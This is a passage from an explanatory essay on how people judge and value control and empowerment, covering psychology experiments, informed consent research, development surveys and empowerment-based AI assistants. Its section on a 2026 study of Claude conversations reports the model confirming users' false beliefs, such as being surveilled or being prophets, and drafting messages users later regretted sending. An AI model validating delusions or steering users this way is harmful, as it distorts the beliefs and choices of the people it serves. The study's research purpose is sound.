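People can also be wrong about whether they made something happen. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) proposed in *Apparent Mental Causation* that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. This happens when the thought comes just before the action, matches it, and no other cause is obvious. They compare it to looking at a tree on a windless day. If a certain branch kept moving just after you thought it would, you would start to feel that you were moving it.

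They tested the idea on 51 students. Each student sat opposite a second person, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty small objects, such as a plastic swan. Every half-minute or so, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop."

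The student also heard the names of objects through headphones. Four times, the experimenters told their accomplice to force the cursor to stop on an object that the student heard named at about that time. On average, students rated these forced stops as 52% intended, compared with 56% for stops the accomplice did not force. Ratings for forced stops were higher when the student heard the name one or five seconds before the stop than when the name came thirty seconds before or one second after.

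Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing an object's name had led students to steer towards it. When students were free to stop anywhere, they stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object after hearing its name and 7.83 centimetres from it after hearing an unrelated word, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The accomplice couldn't always force the stop, so each of the four timings has usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students gave usable ratings for all four. The question was also ambiguous. The students had their fingers on the board and had agreed to stop during the music, so they intended to make *a* stop. A rating of 52% could mean that they thought they had made it jointly, which would not be much of an illusion, because they had been moving the board with somebody else.

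Experiments with other tasks have produced similar results, which supports the general idea but does not replicate the original study. According to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, people reported some control over another person's arm movements when they had heard words that matched those movements. In *Everyday magical powers* (2006), people were more likely to think they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the experimenters had first led them to have evil thoughts about the victim. Spectators who pictured a basketball player succeeding were more likely to feel that they had contributed to his success. According to the 2026 review, inference of this kind can't fully explain the feeling of control, which also depends on how well the brain's predictions of a movement match sensory feedback.

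If Wegner and Wheatley are even partly right, people sometimes work out what they have done from the evidence, much as an onlooker would. This is a difficulty for Anscombe's view that a person acting intentionally knows what she is doing without observation. But the informed chooser's knowledge that she is lighting the blue lamp does not depend on a feeling that comes after the press, so this doubt applies less to her.

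### Judging what a button does

The psychologist Martin Seligman, who studied people and animals, proposed that being stuck where one's actions have no effect, or only random effects, can damage mental health. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, name this theory of "learned helplessness" among the ideas behind the formal measure. The theory suggested that depressed people would underestimate their control.

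Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested this prediction in 1979. In a series of experiments, they used a questionnaire to class students as depressed or not depressed. On each of 40 trials, a student chose whether to press a button, and a green light either came on or didn't. At the end, the student rated her control over the light from 0 to 100.

To say whether a rating was right, Alloy and Abramson needed a measure of actual control. They used contingency, the difference between the chance of the outcome with the act and the chance without it:

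ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise, ΔP is 0.5. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, ΔP is 0, and the person has no control even though the light usually comes on. She also has control if ΔP is negative, because she can make the light more likely to come on by not pressing the button.

Contingency and mutual information are both zero when the act makes no difference to the outcome and highest when it fully determines the outcome. Between these extremes, they can rank cases differently. The last column of this table assumes that the person presses on half the trials.

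| Light after a press | Light without a press | ΔP | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.55 bits |
| 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.31 bits |
| 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.19 bits |
| 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 bits |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 bits |

The second and third rows have the same contingency, but the second has more mutual information because not pressing the button always leads to the same result. Contingency doesn't depend on how often the person presses. In this respect it is closer to capacity empowerment than to effective empowerment, which would be 0 bits for someone who pressed every time. But that person couldn't work out ΔP from her own experience, because she would never see what happens when she doesn't press.

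Contingency concerns one particular outcome, so it can be positive or negative, whereas mutual information can't be negative. For the misinformed chooser, the button labelled "red" actually lights another lamp. The red lamp never comes on when she presses this button, and comes on a third of the time when she presses the other three equally often. The ΔP between pressing it and getting the red lamp is therefore −1/3, which shows that the label is wrong. But like mutual information, contingency can't distinguish the coin-flipper from the informed chooser, because both have a ΔP of 1 for each lamp and its own button.

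When the button had some real effect, both groups of students judged their control fairly well. When it had none, the depressed students were still roughly right, but the nondepressed students overestimated their control if the light came on often or won them money. The nondepressed students also underestimated their real control when they didn't want the outcome. Alloy and Abramson asked in their title whether depressed people were "sadder but wiser", and the idea that depressed people see their own control more accurately became known as depressive realism.

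*Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* describes a similar task, in which people press one of two keys to try to make a happy face appear. They report some control if the face appears 75% of the time whichever key they press, but little or none if it appears 25% of the time.

A person may get this impression of control by paying most attention to the times she acted and succeeded. Suppose she presses on 32 of the 40 trials, and the light comes on in 24 of those and in 6 of the other 8. The rate is 75% either way, so she has no control. But she has seen the light follow her press 24 times, and has had only 8 chances to notice that it comes on just as often when she doesn't press.

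The tendency to overestimate control over frequent or welcome outcomes has held up better than depressive realism. Rachel Msetfi and colleagues (2005) found the difference between depressed and non-depressed people only when the gaps between trials were long. A review of 75 studies by Michael Moore and David Fresco (2012), which also covered other kinds of judgment, found a very small overall difference, with both groups somewhat too optimistic. In 2022, Amelia Dev and colleagues published their plans in advance and then repeated the button task with about 250 online workers and 134 students. They found no sign that people with more symptoms of depression were better at judging their control.

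### What people give up for control

People may value control even when it brings them no more money. Prachi Mistry and Mimi Liljeholm, at the University of California, Irvine, tested this in "Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control" (2016). Participants played slot machines in a simulated casino. The machines paid out coloured tokens, and the amount of money each colour was worth could change. Before each round, participants chose a room with two machines and could play only those two until the round ended.

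In some rooms, the two machines gave the various colours with similar probabilities, so it hardly mattered which one a person played. In others, the probabilities were very different. Mistry and Liljeholm call this difference instrumental divergence. If P₁ and P₂ are the two machines' probabilities for the colours, it is

D = H(½P₁ + ½P₂) − ½H(P₁) − ½H(P₂)

D equals the mutual information between machine and token for someone who plays both machines equally often. It is 1 bit if one machine always gives red tokens and the other always gives blue, and 0 if both give the same mixture. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether people like the quantity that the formal measure describes.

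When two rooms offered the same expected winnings and were equally unpredictable, participants tended to prefer the one with more divergence. This could have been a taste for variety, since machines that differ produce a wider range of tokens. In a second experiment, participants chose between the machines themselves in some rooms, while in others a computer chose for them, which could offer the same variety but no control. The results suggested that participants valued the control itself. Kaitlyn Norton and Liljeholm (2020) later found that they predicted people's choices of room better by treating divergence as a kind of reward than by counting money alone.

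Liking divergence makes sense for someone whose wishes may change. If red tokens become worthless, a person with two different machines can switch to the one that produces blue tokens. But the participants had first learned which machine produced which colours, so the experiments don't show that people would value divergence if they knew nothing about the machines. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith's driving experiment has the same limitation.

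In "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights" (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much people value keeping a decision. One participant had the right to choose a project and decide how much to spend on making it succeed. She could keep this right or hand it to a second participant, whose interests partly differed from hers. She had to state the least the second participant would have to spend on the project for her to hand over the right. At that level of spending, keeping the right and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

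Each of these two options amounts to a gamble with known prizes and probabilities. Bartling and his co-authors later had the same participants value the two gambles with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about the money would have valued them equally. On average, participants put a value about 17% higher on the gamble that had come with giving up the decision, so they had been demanding extra compensation for losing control. A large majority did so to some degree.

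It is less clear what they were paying for. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel (2017) ran an experiment to separate three possible reasons for wanting to decide: influencing one's own results, influencing somebody else's, and keeping other people from influencing one's own. The last was the strongest, which fits Pettit's concern with depending on another person's will better than the formal measure. If a woman's button works only half the time, her capacity is the same whether the cause is a loose wire or another person's equally random veto, though many people would mind the veto more.

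### Options and self-direction

Having options is also a different experience from feeling that one directs one's own actions. Johnmarshall Reeve, Glen Nix and Diane Hamm examined both in 2003, using self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation that treats autonomy as a basic need. The theory had described the experience of self-determination as a combination of three feelings: that one has a choice, that one's action starts with oneself, and that one is acting willingly and without pressure.

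Reeve and his co-authors compared statistical models of how three feelings are related in people working on tasks: acting willingly, being the source of one's actions, and having a choice. The first two grouped together and were associated with interest in the task, but the feeling of having a choice did not fit well with them. A person can feel pushed into taking one of several options, or gladly take the only one available.

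They also compared two kinds of choice. With a choice of *options*, people pick from a list someone else drew up, such as a list of puzzles to solve. With a choice of *actions*, people keep making decisions as they work, such as how to continue and when to switch to something else. Only the choice of actions made people feel more self-determined and more interested in what they were doing.

Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson (2008), however, combined 41 studies and found that giving people choices generally increased their interest in a task, sometimes even when the choices had little to do with the task. The two findings are compatible if a choice of options helps in some settings and not in others, but together they show that more options don't always make people feel more self-directed.

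By Reeve and colleagues' account, the single-minded chooser could feel completely self-determined, because she lights the red lamp willingly and of her own accord. The coin-flipper might feel the same if she enjoys her routine, or she might feel controlled by the coin.

### Scales of psychological empowerment

Research on "psychological empowerment" relies mostly on questionnaires. Gretchen Spreitzer published the best-known one for workplaces in 1995, after testing it on 393 managers at an industrial company and 128 lower-level employees at an insurance company. It has three statements for each of the four beliefs: meaning, competence, self-determination and impact. For instance, workers say how strongly they agree that they have a large impact on what happens in their department.

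Suppose a company asks its staff for suggestions every week and then shreds the forms. An employee who doesn't know this may agree strongly with every questionnaire statement about impact. Her subjective empowerment is also high, because she believes that different suggestions have different results, but she has no capacity to influence the company this way. If a colleague tells her the truth, her questionnaire score will fall although she has lost no power. She may even gain some, since she can now try something else.

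In 1995, the community psychologist Marc Zimmerman described psychological empowerment as having three parts. The first is a person's belief in her own competence and control. The second is her understanding of her surroundings, including who holds power, what resources she needs and how to get them. The third is what she does, such as joining a tenants' association. A person who only feels powerful therefore doesn't meet his full definition. But belief is the easiest part to measure with a questionnaire, and many studies have measured only that.

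Stephanie Riger criticised this tendency in "What's Wrong with Empowerment" (1993), arguing that psychologists often study people's sense of empowerment instead of their actual power over resources and policies. A programme may raise participants' self-esteem and confidence without giving them any more say over their housing, schools or wages. Researchers who count such a programme as a success help to preserve the arrangements that left people powerless. Riger also objected that the idea of empowerment favours individual mastery and control over cooperation and community.

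The scales are still useful for some purposes, because people's beliefs affect whether they use the power they have. A tenant who is sure that nobody will listen to her may never file the form that would save her home. Spreitzer was also explicit that she was measuring a state of mind. Riger's criticism applies when somebody treats the score as a measure of power. To answer it, a researcher would need a separate record of what changed when people acted, as Alloy and Abramson had for the green light.

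### Conversations with an AI model

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and looked for disempowerment that people might not notice. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she cares more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express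 her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

This definition is almost the reverse of capacity empowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values. In the four-button room, the misinformed chooser is disempowered by her false beliefs, and the manipulated chooser is disempowered if the planted wish conflicts with her values. The single-minded chooser is not disempowered. The uninformed chooser is harder to place because she lacks true beliefs about the buttons but has no false ones.

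On this definition, neither relying on someone else nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigator loses nothing that matters to her values. Deferring to a doctor harms patients only if it leads to false beliefs or to decisions that don't reflect what they care about.

Researchers can't see a person's values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of the stronger version's ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user expressing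 regret or acting on a false belief.

| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The second column can exceed the first because it includes conversations with moderate potential. The second column's figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

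In the worst cases of distorted belief, Claude told users they were right that they were under surveillance, or that they really were prophets. It endorsed users' existing beliefs more often than it invented false claims. In cases of distorted action, it typically wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users sent them and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

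In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that users asked Claude what to do, or asked it to write something for them, and accepted the answer with little resistance. It stresses that Claude was not usually pushing them in a direction of its choosing. Like the coin-flipper, these users had chosen to hand over the decision, but Claude's answers, unlike a coin toss, depended on what they told it.

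To find out how users felt, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and they probably rate the best and worst ones most often. In this set, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kinds of conversation they rated had changed.

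Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average, for all three types. Approval fell below average where there were signs that a user had acted or judged against her values. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. In the main sample, some people who came to believe in conspiracies had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most of them still believed what Claude had confirmed.

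## How do medicine and development surveys decide whether a choice counts?

Surgeons must know before an operation whether the patient has really agreed to it, and development agencies want to know whether a loan or a training course gave women more control over their lives. Both fields need tests usable in a clinic or a village. Doctors and medical ethicists focus on what a person understood and whether anyone controlled her. Development researchers mostly ask who makes the decisions in a household, and some also ask why people act as they do.

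### Intention, understanding and freedom from control

The best-known test in medicine comes from Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). On their account, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. They apply the test to single actions because even a capable adult may make a particular choice in ignorance or under pressure.

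Beauchamp developed the test further with James Childress in a textbook chapter, *Respect for Autonomy*. They treat intention as all or nothing, since an act either matches the person's plan or doesn't. The other two conditions, understanding and freedom from control, come in degrees. A patient can understand an operation well or badly, and a threat can be mild or severe. Hardly anybody understands a medical procedure completely or decides free of all influence, so requiring either would exclude nearly every real choice. They ask only for a "substantial" degree of both, and would set the threshold to suit the decision, such as whether to have surgery or which university to attend.

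A patient with substantial understanding knows that she is giving permission and what she is permitting. She needs the facts that matter to her decision, not everything a surgeon knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for choosing those facts: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. A singer, for example, may care about a small risk to her voice that most patients would ignore.

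The three conditions include no test of whether a person's desires are authentically hers. Faden and Beauchamp considered adding one but did not. Beauchamp and Childress object that theories like Frankfurt's, which require a person to endorse her own desires, exclude too many choices. A man who cheats on his wife while wishing he were not that sort of man still chooses to do it, and so does a shopper who buys snacks without having reflected on her taste for them. They also count a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion as autonomous, even though he learned his faith as a child. If his religious upbringing disqualified his choice, they argue, many choices other people make out of trust in an institution would be disqualified too. But *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* proposes authenticity as a fourth condition.

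### Permission and paperwork

To give informed consent, a patient must act autonomously and also authorise what the doctor does. Someone who authorises a procedure uses her own authority to let another person act, and takes on some of the responsibility. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often submit to doctors in much the same way.

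Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this autonomous authorisation from *effective* consent, which satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. Either can exist without the other. In one of their examples, Carol, aged nineteen, gives a kidney to her badly injured twin. She has thought about doing this for years and discusses it at length with the transplant team, so her authorisation is autonomous. But it is not legally effective, because her state's legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. A North Carolina statute allowed the opposite. It treated a patient's signature as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient herself did not.

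A patient who signs a consent form without reading it is a harder case. Beauchamp and Childress allow that she may be trusting the doctor, and so may autonomously authorise the doctor to proceed. But she has not autonomously authorised the procedure, because she doesn't know what it is. A patient may even hand over all her medical decisions this way. Like the coin-flipper, she then chooses how the decision is made, but not the result.

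Faden and Beauchamp would call consent rules good if they produce many autonomous authorisations, turn away few people like Carol, and accept few signatures from people who did not understand. Applying this standard requires evidence about what people who sign have understood.

### What trial participants understand

Much of this evidence comes from clinical trials, which test treatments on volunteers. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each volunteer gets, and some may get a placebo, which has no active ingredient. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what participants, or the parents of child participants, had understood about the trial.

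| What participants had to understand | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. The studies varied widely, and the true average for randomisation could plausibly be from about 41% to 63%. Tam and colleagues found no improvement in any of these figures over 30 years.

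Some of the errors may be failures of memory, because researchers often questioned participants weeks or months after they had signed. The longer researchers waited, the less likely participants were to name a risk. But the figures may also overstate understanding. Participants did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words, probably because a person can guess the right answer from a list.

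The averages also hide large differences between groups. *The reality of informed consent*, a later review, cites a study in which 85% of urban participants but 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* (2024) found that, among people who had taken part in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia, about 26% knew that the survey was research and 27% knew that they could withdraw. *Supporting recruitment into complex trials* (2026) reports interviews with three people in a British trial of a back pain treatment, one of whom did not know that they had agreed to take part.

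A trial participant who doesn't realise that treatment is assigned at random misjudges how much influence her decision has. Suppose a new drug is available only in a trial, where half the volunteers get it and half get a placebo. She has an even chance of getting the drug if she joins and no chance if she declines, so the channel capacity from her decision to whether she gets the drug is about 0.32 bits. If she thinks everyone who joins gets the drug, her subjective empowerment is 1 bit.

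Participants may not notice such gaps in their understanding. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 healthy American adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention trial. Each person read a randomly assigned form, either the 21-page consent form from the real trial, a 14-page version in simpler language, or a 3-page summary, and then answered 14 questions without looking back. Average scores were about 66% for the long form, 79% for the medium and 69% for the short. Yet 93% of those who read the long form felt well informed or very well informed, nearly the same share as in the other two groups. Real volunteers might score higher because they can also talk to research staff. But the experiment shows that clearer writing improves understanding, and that asking people whether they feel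 informed is a poor way to measure how much they understand.

A signature is therefore good evidence that somebody followed the procedure, but much weaker evidence that the signer knew what she was agreeing to. The chance that she understood randomisation is close to 50%.

### When understanding fails

Philosophers disagree about whether a signature without understanding can be valid consent. Faden and Beauchamp's account implies that such a signature is not an autonomous authorisation. Gopal Sreenivasan, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, and Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich have argued in different ways that consent can be valid if the researchers explained the trial honestly and gave the person a fair chance to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a patient may fail to understand a simple explanation because she made no effort to listen, and that it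 then seems harsh to blame the doctor.

The two sides disagree about what consent is for. An honest explanation may be enough if the purpose is to stop doctors from deceiving or exploiting people, but patients must also understand the explanation if the purpose is to let them control what happens to them. The second view better explains why a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent.

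Refusals follow a different rule from consent. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct her. Her refusal fails the understanding condition as clearly as uninformed consent would, but doctors still may not operate on her by force. Understanding matters most when a person gives someone else permission to act on her; her power to keep others away from her body does not depend on it in the same way.

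### Gaining the ability to choose

The most influential definition of empowerment in development research comes from the economist Naila Kabeer. *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer 1999) describes empowerment as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. Strategic choices are those that shape the rest of a life, such as whom to marry, whether to have children and how to earn a living. By this definition, a rich man who has always had such choices may be powerful, but he has not been empowered. Capacity empowerment, by contrast, describes a situation at one moment, regardless of what came before.

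Kabeer divides the ability to choose into three parts. Resources include money, land, education, and the people and institutions a person can rely on. Agency is the ability to set goals and act on them, which covers bargaining and quiet resistance as well as open decisions. Achievements are the results. A difference in results shows a difference in power only if people would have chosen differently had they been able to. Of two women without children, one may have decided not to have them while the other had no say.

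She also considers whether a person could have *imagined* choosing otherwise. Some customs seem so natural that the people who follow them never think of an alternative. A woman who has never heard of anyone refusing an arranged marriage may agree to hers without any pressure, but her agreement is weak evidence of what she would have done if refusal had seemed possible. This condition goes further than the medical test, which requires a patient to understand her options but not to be able to question the customs that made her want one of them.

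The International Food Policy Research Institute's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) adopts Kabeer's definition for the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, the institute's survey tool. The version of the index it describes scores each person on ten indicators, and someone who does well enough on only five of them counts as disempowered.

### "Who decides?"

Most large surveys ask about decisions, because interviewers cannot easily ask what somebody might have imagined. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover dozens of developing countries, have included such questions since the late 1990s. An interviewer asks who usually makes decisions about, for example, a woman's own health care or large household purchases. Researchers commonly count a woman as having a "say" if she decides alone or jointly with somebody else.

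Seymour and Peterman (2017), in *Understanding the Measurement of Women's Autonomy*, explain why answers about who makes a decision are hard to interpret. A couple who "decide together" may have compromised, or the wife may have given in. A woman who decides alone about her children's schooling may wish her husband would help, while another may be glad to leave decisions about livestock to her husband. The answers don't show whether the arrangement suits the woman, which matters if agency means pursuing goals she values.

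Researchers can choose better survey questions by comparing the answers with in-depth interviews. In a 2023 study, Seema Jayachandran, Monica Biradavolu and Jan Cooper interviewed 209 women in the Indian state of Haryana at length and scored each woman's agency from the conversation. The women also answered a long list of ordinary survey questions. The researchers then used statistical methods to find the five questions that best predicted the interview scores. Those five did about as well as the whole list. A survey this short is cheap to run, but it can be no more accurate than the researchers' judgments about the interviews.

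### The Relative Autonomy Index

Another approach is to ask people *why* they act as they do. The Relative Autonomy Index comes from self-determination theory, which arranges motives on a scale from pressure by others to the person's own values and interests. In the version that Seymour and Peterman used, a person rated three statements about her actions in some part of life, such as growing crops, from 1 ("never true") to 4 ("always true"):

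- She acts to avoid punishment or gain a reward (E).
- She acts to avoid blame, or so that other people will speak well of her (B).
- She acts from her own values or interests (V).

Her score is

RAI = 3V − 2E − B

Reward and punishment get the larger negative weight because in the theory they are the most controlling motives. The score ranges from −9 to 9. A woman might tend the family's vegetables because she enjoys it (V = 4), sometimes to avoid her husband's anger (E = 2), and often because neighbours would talk if she didn't (B = 3). Her score would be 12 − 4 − 3 = 5. Since the weights add up to zero, anyone who gives all three statements the same rating scores 0.

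A positive score means a person reports that her own values outweigh the pressure. The index therefore measures felt empowerment, although it is more specific than a general question about feeling in control. It doesn't measure what her actions achieve or whether she understands their effects.

### Bangladesh and Ghana

Seymour and Peterman compared the two kinds of question, using surveys of 4,563 households in rural Bangladesh and 2,672 in northern Ghana, each with at least one man and one woman. In Bangladesh, 78% of the men but 2% of the women said they alone decided about agricultural production, and half the women said they had no input. Yet the women's average autonomy score for this work was 4.14, almost as high as the men's 4.34. In Ghana, 69% of the women said they had no input, and their average score was 3.86, compared with 4.78 for the men.

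The researchers then tested whether people who made more decisions felt more autonomous than otherwise similar people. The results varied by country, type of decision and sex. In Bangladesh, women who shared agricultural decisions had higher autonomy scores, while making them alone made almost no difference. Women there who shared more decisions about personal matters, such as health and religion, had lower scores, while men who decided alone about personal matters had higher scores. Among women in Ghana, neither making agricultural decisions alone nor sharing them clearly predicted how autonomous they felt.

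Farming customs may explain part of this. Men cultivate most plots in Bangladesh, so a woman there may see any say in farming as a gain. In Ghana, husbands and wives often farm separate plots, and a woman who has to share decisions about hers may see sharing them as a loss.

The links were also weak. In the main analyses, decision-making, age, education, wealth and the other recorded characteristics together explained only about 2% to 7% of the variation in autonomy scores, so one could infer very little about how autonomous a woman felt from which decisions she made, or the reverse.

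Each kind of question has its own faults, which would weaken the measured link between power and felt autonomy even if the two were closely related. Husbands and wives often disagreed about who decided. They agreed on who chose the crops in 74% of households in Ghana but only 28% in Bangladesh. For daily tasks in Bangladesh, the figure was 5%, perhaps because each spouse was thinking of his or her own tasks. Disagreement can be informative, since another study of the same Bangladeshi data found that women did better on several measures when their husbands acknowledged the women's part in decisions.

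Some people in Bangladesh, Uganda and Haiti found the autonomy questions hard to understand. Bangladeshi women who said they acted from their own values also tended to say they acted for reward or to avoid punishment, although the theory places these motives far apart. The women may have misunderstood the questions, or absorbed social rules so thoroughly that they could not tell the rules from their own wishes.

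Seymour and Peterman (2018) conclude in the published version of *Context and measurement* that research using decision-making questions should examine how the men and women involved see those decisions. This seems right, but it does not follow that felt autonomy is the truer measure. A woman with no say over the farm and a high autonomy score may be content with a fair division of work, or she may never have thought that she could have a say in farming.

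### Adapted preferences

A person's preferences can adjust to what is available, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Seymour and Peterman warn that adaptive preferences could inflate autonomy scores. They cite research in Kerala, India, in which many women saw their household duties as part of their identity as good wives and mothers. Should a researcher or an aid worker discount a choice the person herself endorses?

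Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), argues that governments should not simply accept people's current preferences. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not protest or consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum concludes that a just society should guarantee everyone certain capabilities, including health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people ask for them. She would not force anyone to use these capabilities, since a person with plenty of food may still choose to fast.

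Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), agrees that some preferences deserve suspicion, but denies that the people who hold them lack autonomy. She means preferences that conflict with a person's basic well-being, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. A woman may eat less than her husband because she has worked out that a reputation as a devoted wife is her best protection against being thrown out of the house, not because she believes she deserves less. Someone who treats her as brainwashed will misunderstand her and may take away that protection without replacing it. Khader recommends that aid workers who suspect such a preference talk with the woman about what she wants and what stands in her way.

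Uma Narayan had made a similar point about veiled women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi. They disliked some of the restrictions and resented the effect on their education, but they valued the standing veiling gave them and knew what they would lose by giving it up. Narayan saw their choice as a bargain made within narrow limits, not as blind obedience.

An outsider can reasonably discount such a preference as evidence of a person's well-being, but that does not give anyone the right to take the decision away from her. The woman's acceptance of small meals is poor evidence that she has enough to eat or that her options are good, and a survey that recorded only her satisfaction would miss both problems. Still, doctors respect refusals they think are mistaken, and an agency can likewise dig the well or offer the job and see what she does, without first declaring her present choice invalid.

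A change of mind afterwards is useful evidence, though not proof. The women in Andhra Pradesh may have discovered what they wanted all along, or the organisers may have persuaded them to want something new. The first explanation is more plausible for clean water than it would be for a new religion or a new view of marriage, because people with very different values want clean water.

### The six choosers under both tests

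In the table below, the medical test applies to a person's choice to light the particular lamp that comes on. The last column assumes that each woman says she presses the button entirely because of her own values and interests, and never for reward or to avoid punishment or blame.

| | Medical test | "Who decides?" | Relative Autonomy Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed chooser | Passes | She does | 9 |
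| Coin-flipper | Passes | She does | 9 |
| Uninformed chooser | Fails on understanding | She does | 9 |
| Misinformed chooser | Fails on understanding | She does | 9 |
| Single-minded chooser | Passes | She does | 9 |
| Manipulated chooser | Fails on outside control | She does | 9 |

The coin-flipper passes the medical test because she knows which lamp she is about to light and nobody makes her follow the coin toss. If she could not stop tossing coins, she would fail the test's requirement that a choice be free of control, because Beauchamp and Childress count internal compulsions, as well as other people, as sources of control.

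Whether the uninformed chooser has chosen autonomously depends on how we describe what she did, as in Davidson's account of action. If she knows that she is picking blindly among working buttons, she has autonomously chosen to light a lamp at random, but not to light the blue one in particular. A trial volunteer who understands randomisation is in the same position, and her consent is valid. The misinformed chooser resembles a volunteer who thinks she is certain to get the new drug.

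Both survey methods give all six women the same result, much as capacity empowerment does. An interviewer who hears that a woman decides for herself and for her own reasons will not discover the swapped labels or the hypnotist. But the autonomy questions do detect a problem none of the six has. Suppose a woman's husband names a lamp every evening, choosing each lamp equally often, and she lights it only to avoid punishment. Her effective empowerment is 2 bits, and an interviewer may record that she chooses the lamp. Her Relative Autonomy Index is 3 × 1 − 2 × 4 − 1 = −6.

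Kabeer would not count any of this as empowerment, because the choice of lamp doesn't shape anyone's life. If the lamps stood for four possible careers, her definition would distinguish between some of the women whom the surveys treat alike. The uninformed and misinformed choosers have the resources but can't use them to reach their goals. It would matter whether the single-minded chooser had ever imagined a life in one of the other three careers.

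## What happens when AI assistants are trained to raise a person's empowerment?

Designers usually build an assistant to work out what a person wants and help her get it. If it infers the wrong goal, its help can get in her way. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that assistants instead be trained to increase a person's control over her surroundings, whatever her goal. In their example, a person wants to go down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end, or it could clear a path and let her walk.

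The researchers first tried this on a simulated grid, where blocks hemmed in a simple program that stood for a person. The assistant could move the blocks but wasn't given the program's destination. To score a position, they ran 1,000 random sequences of moves from it and took the logarithm of the number of different results.

With blocks on all four sides, an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded when the true goal was one of them, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't. It sometimes put a block on the square the simulated person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further information about the goal. The assistant trained on empowerment always succeeded, but the trip took 4.8 steps on average, compared with about 2.6 when the other assistant had the right goal on its list.

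### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a craft down between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Its reward in training was

R = R₀ + c × E

Here R₀ is the ordinary reward for playing well, E is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is the weight given to E. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so at each moment the computer simulated ten flights with random commands and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

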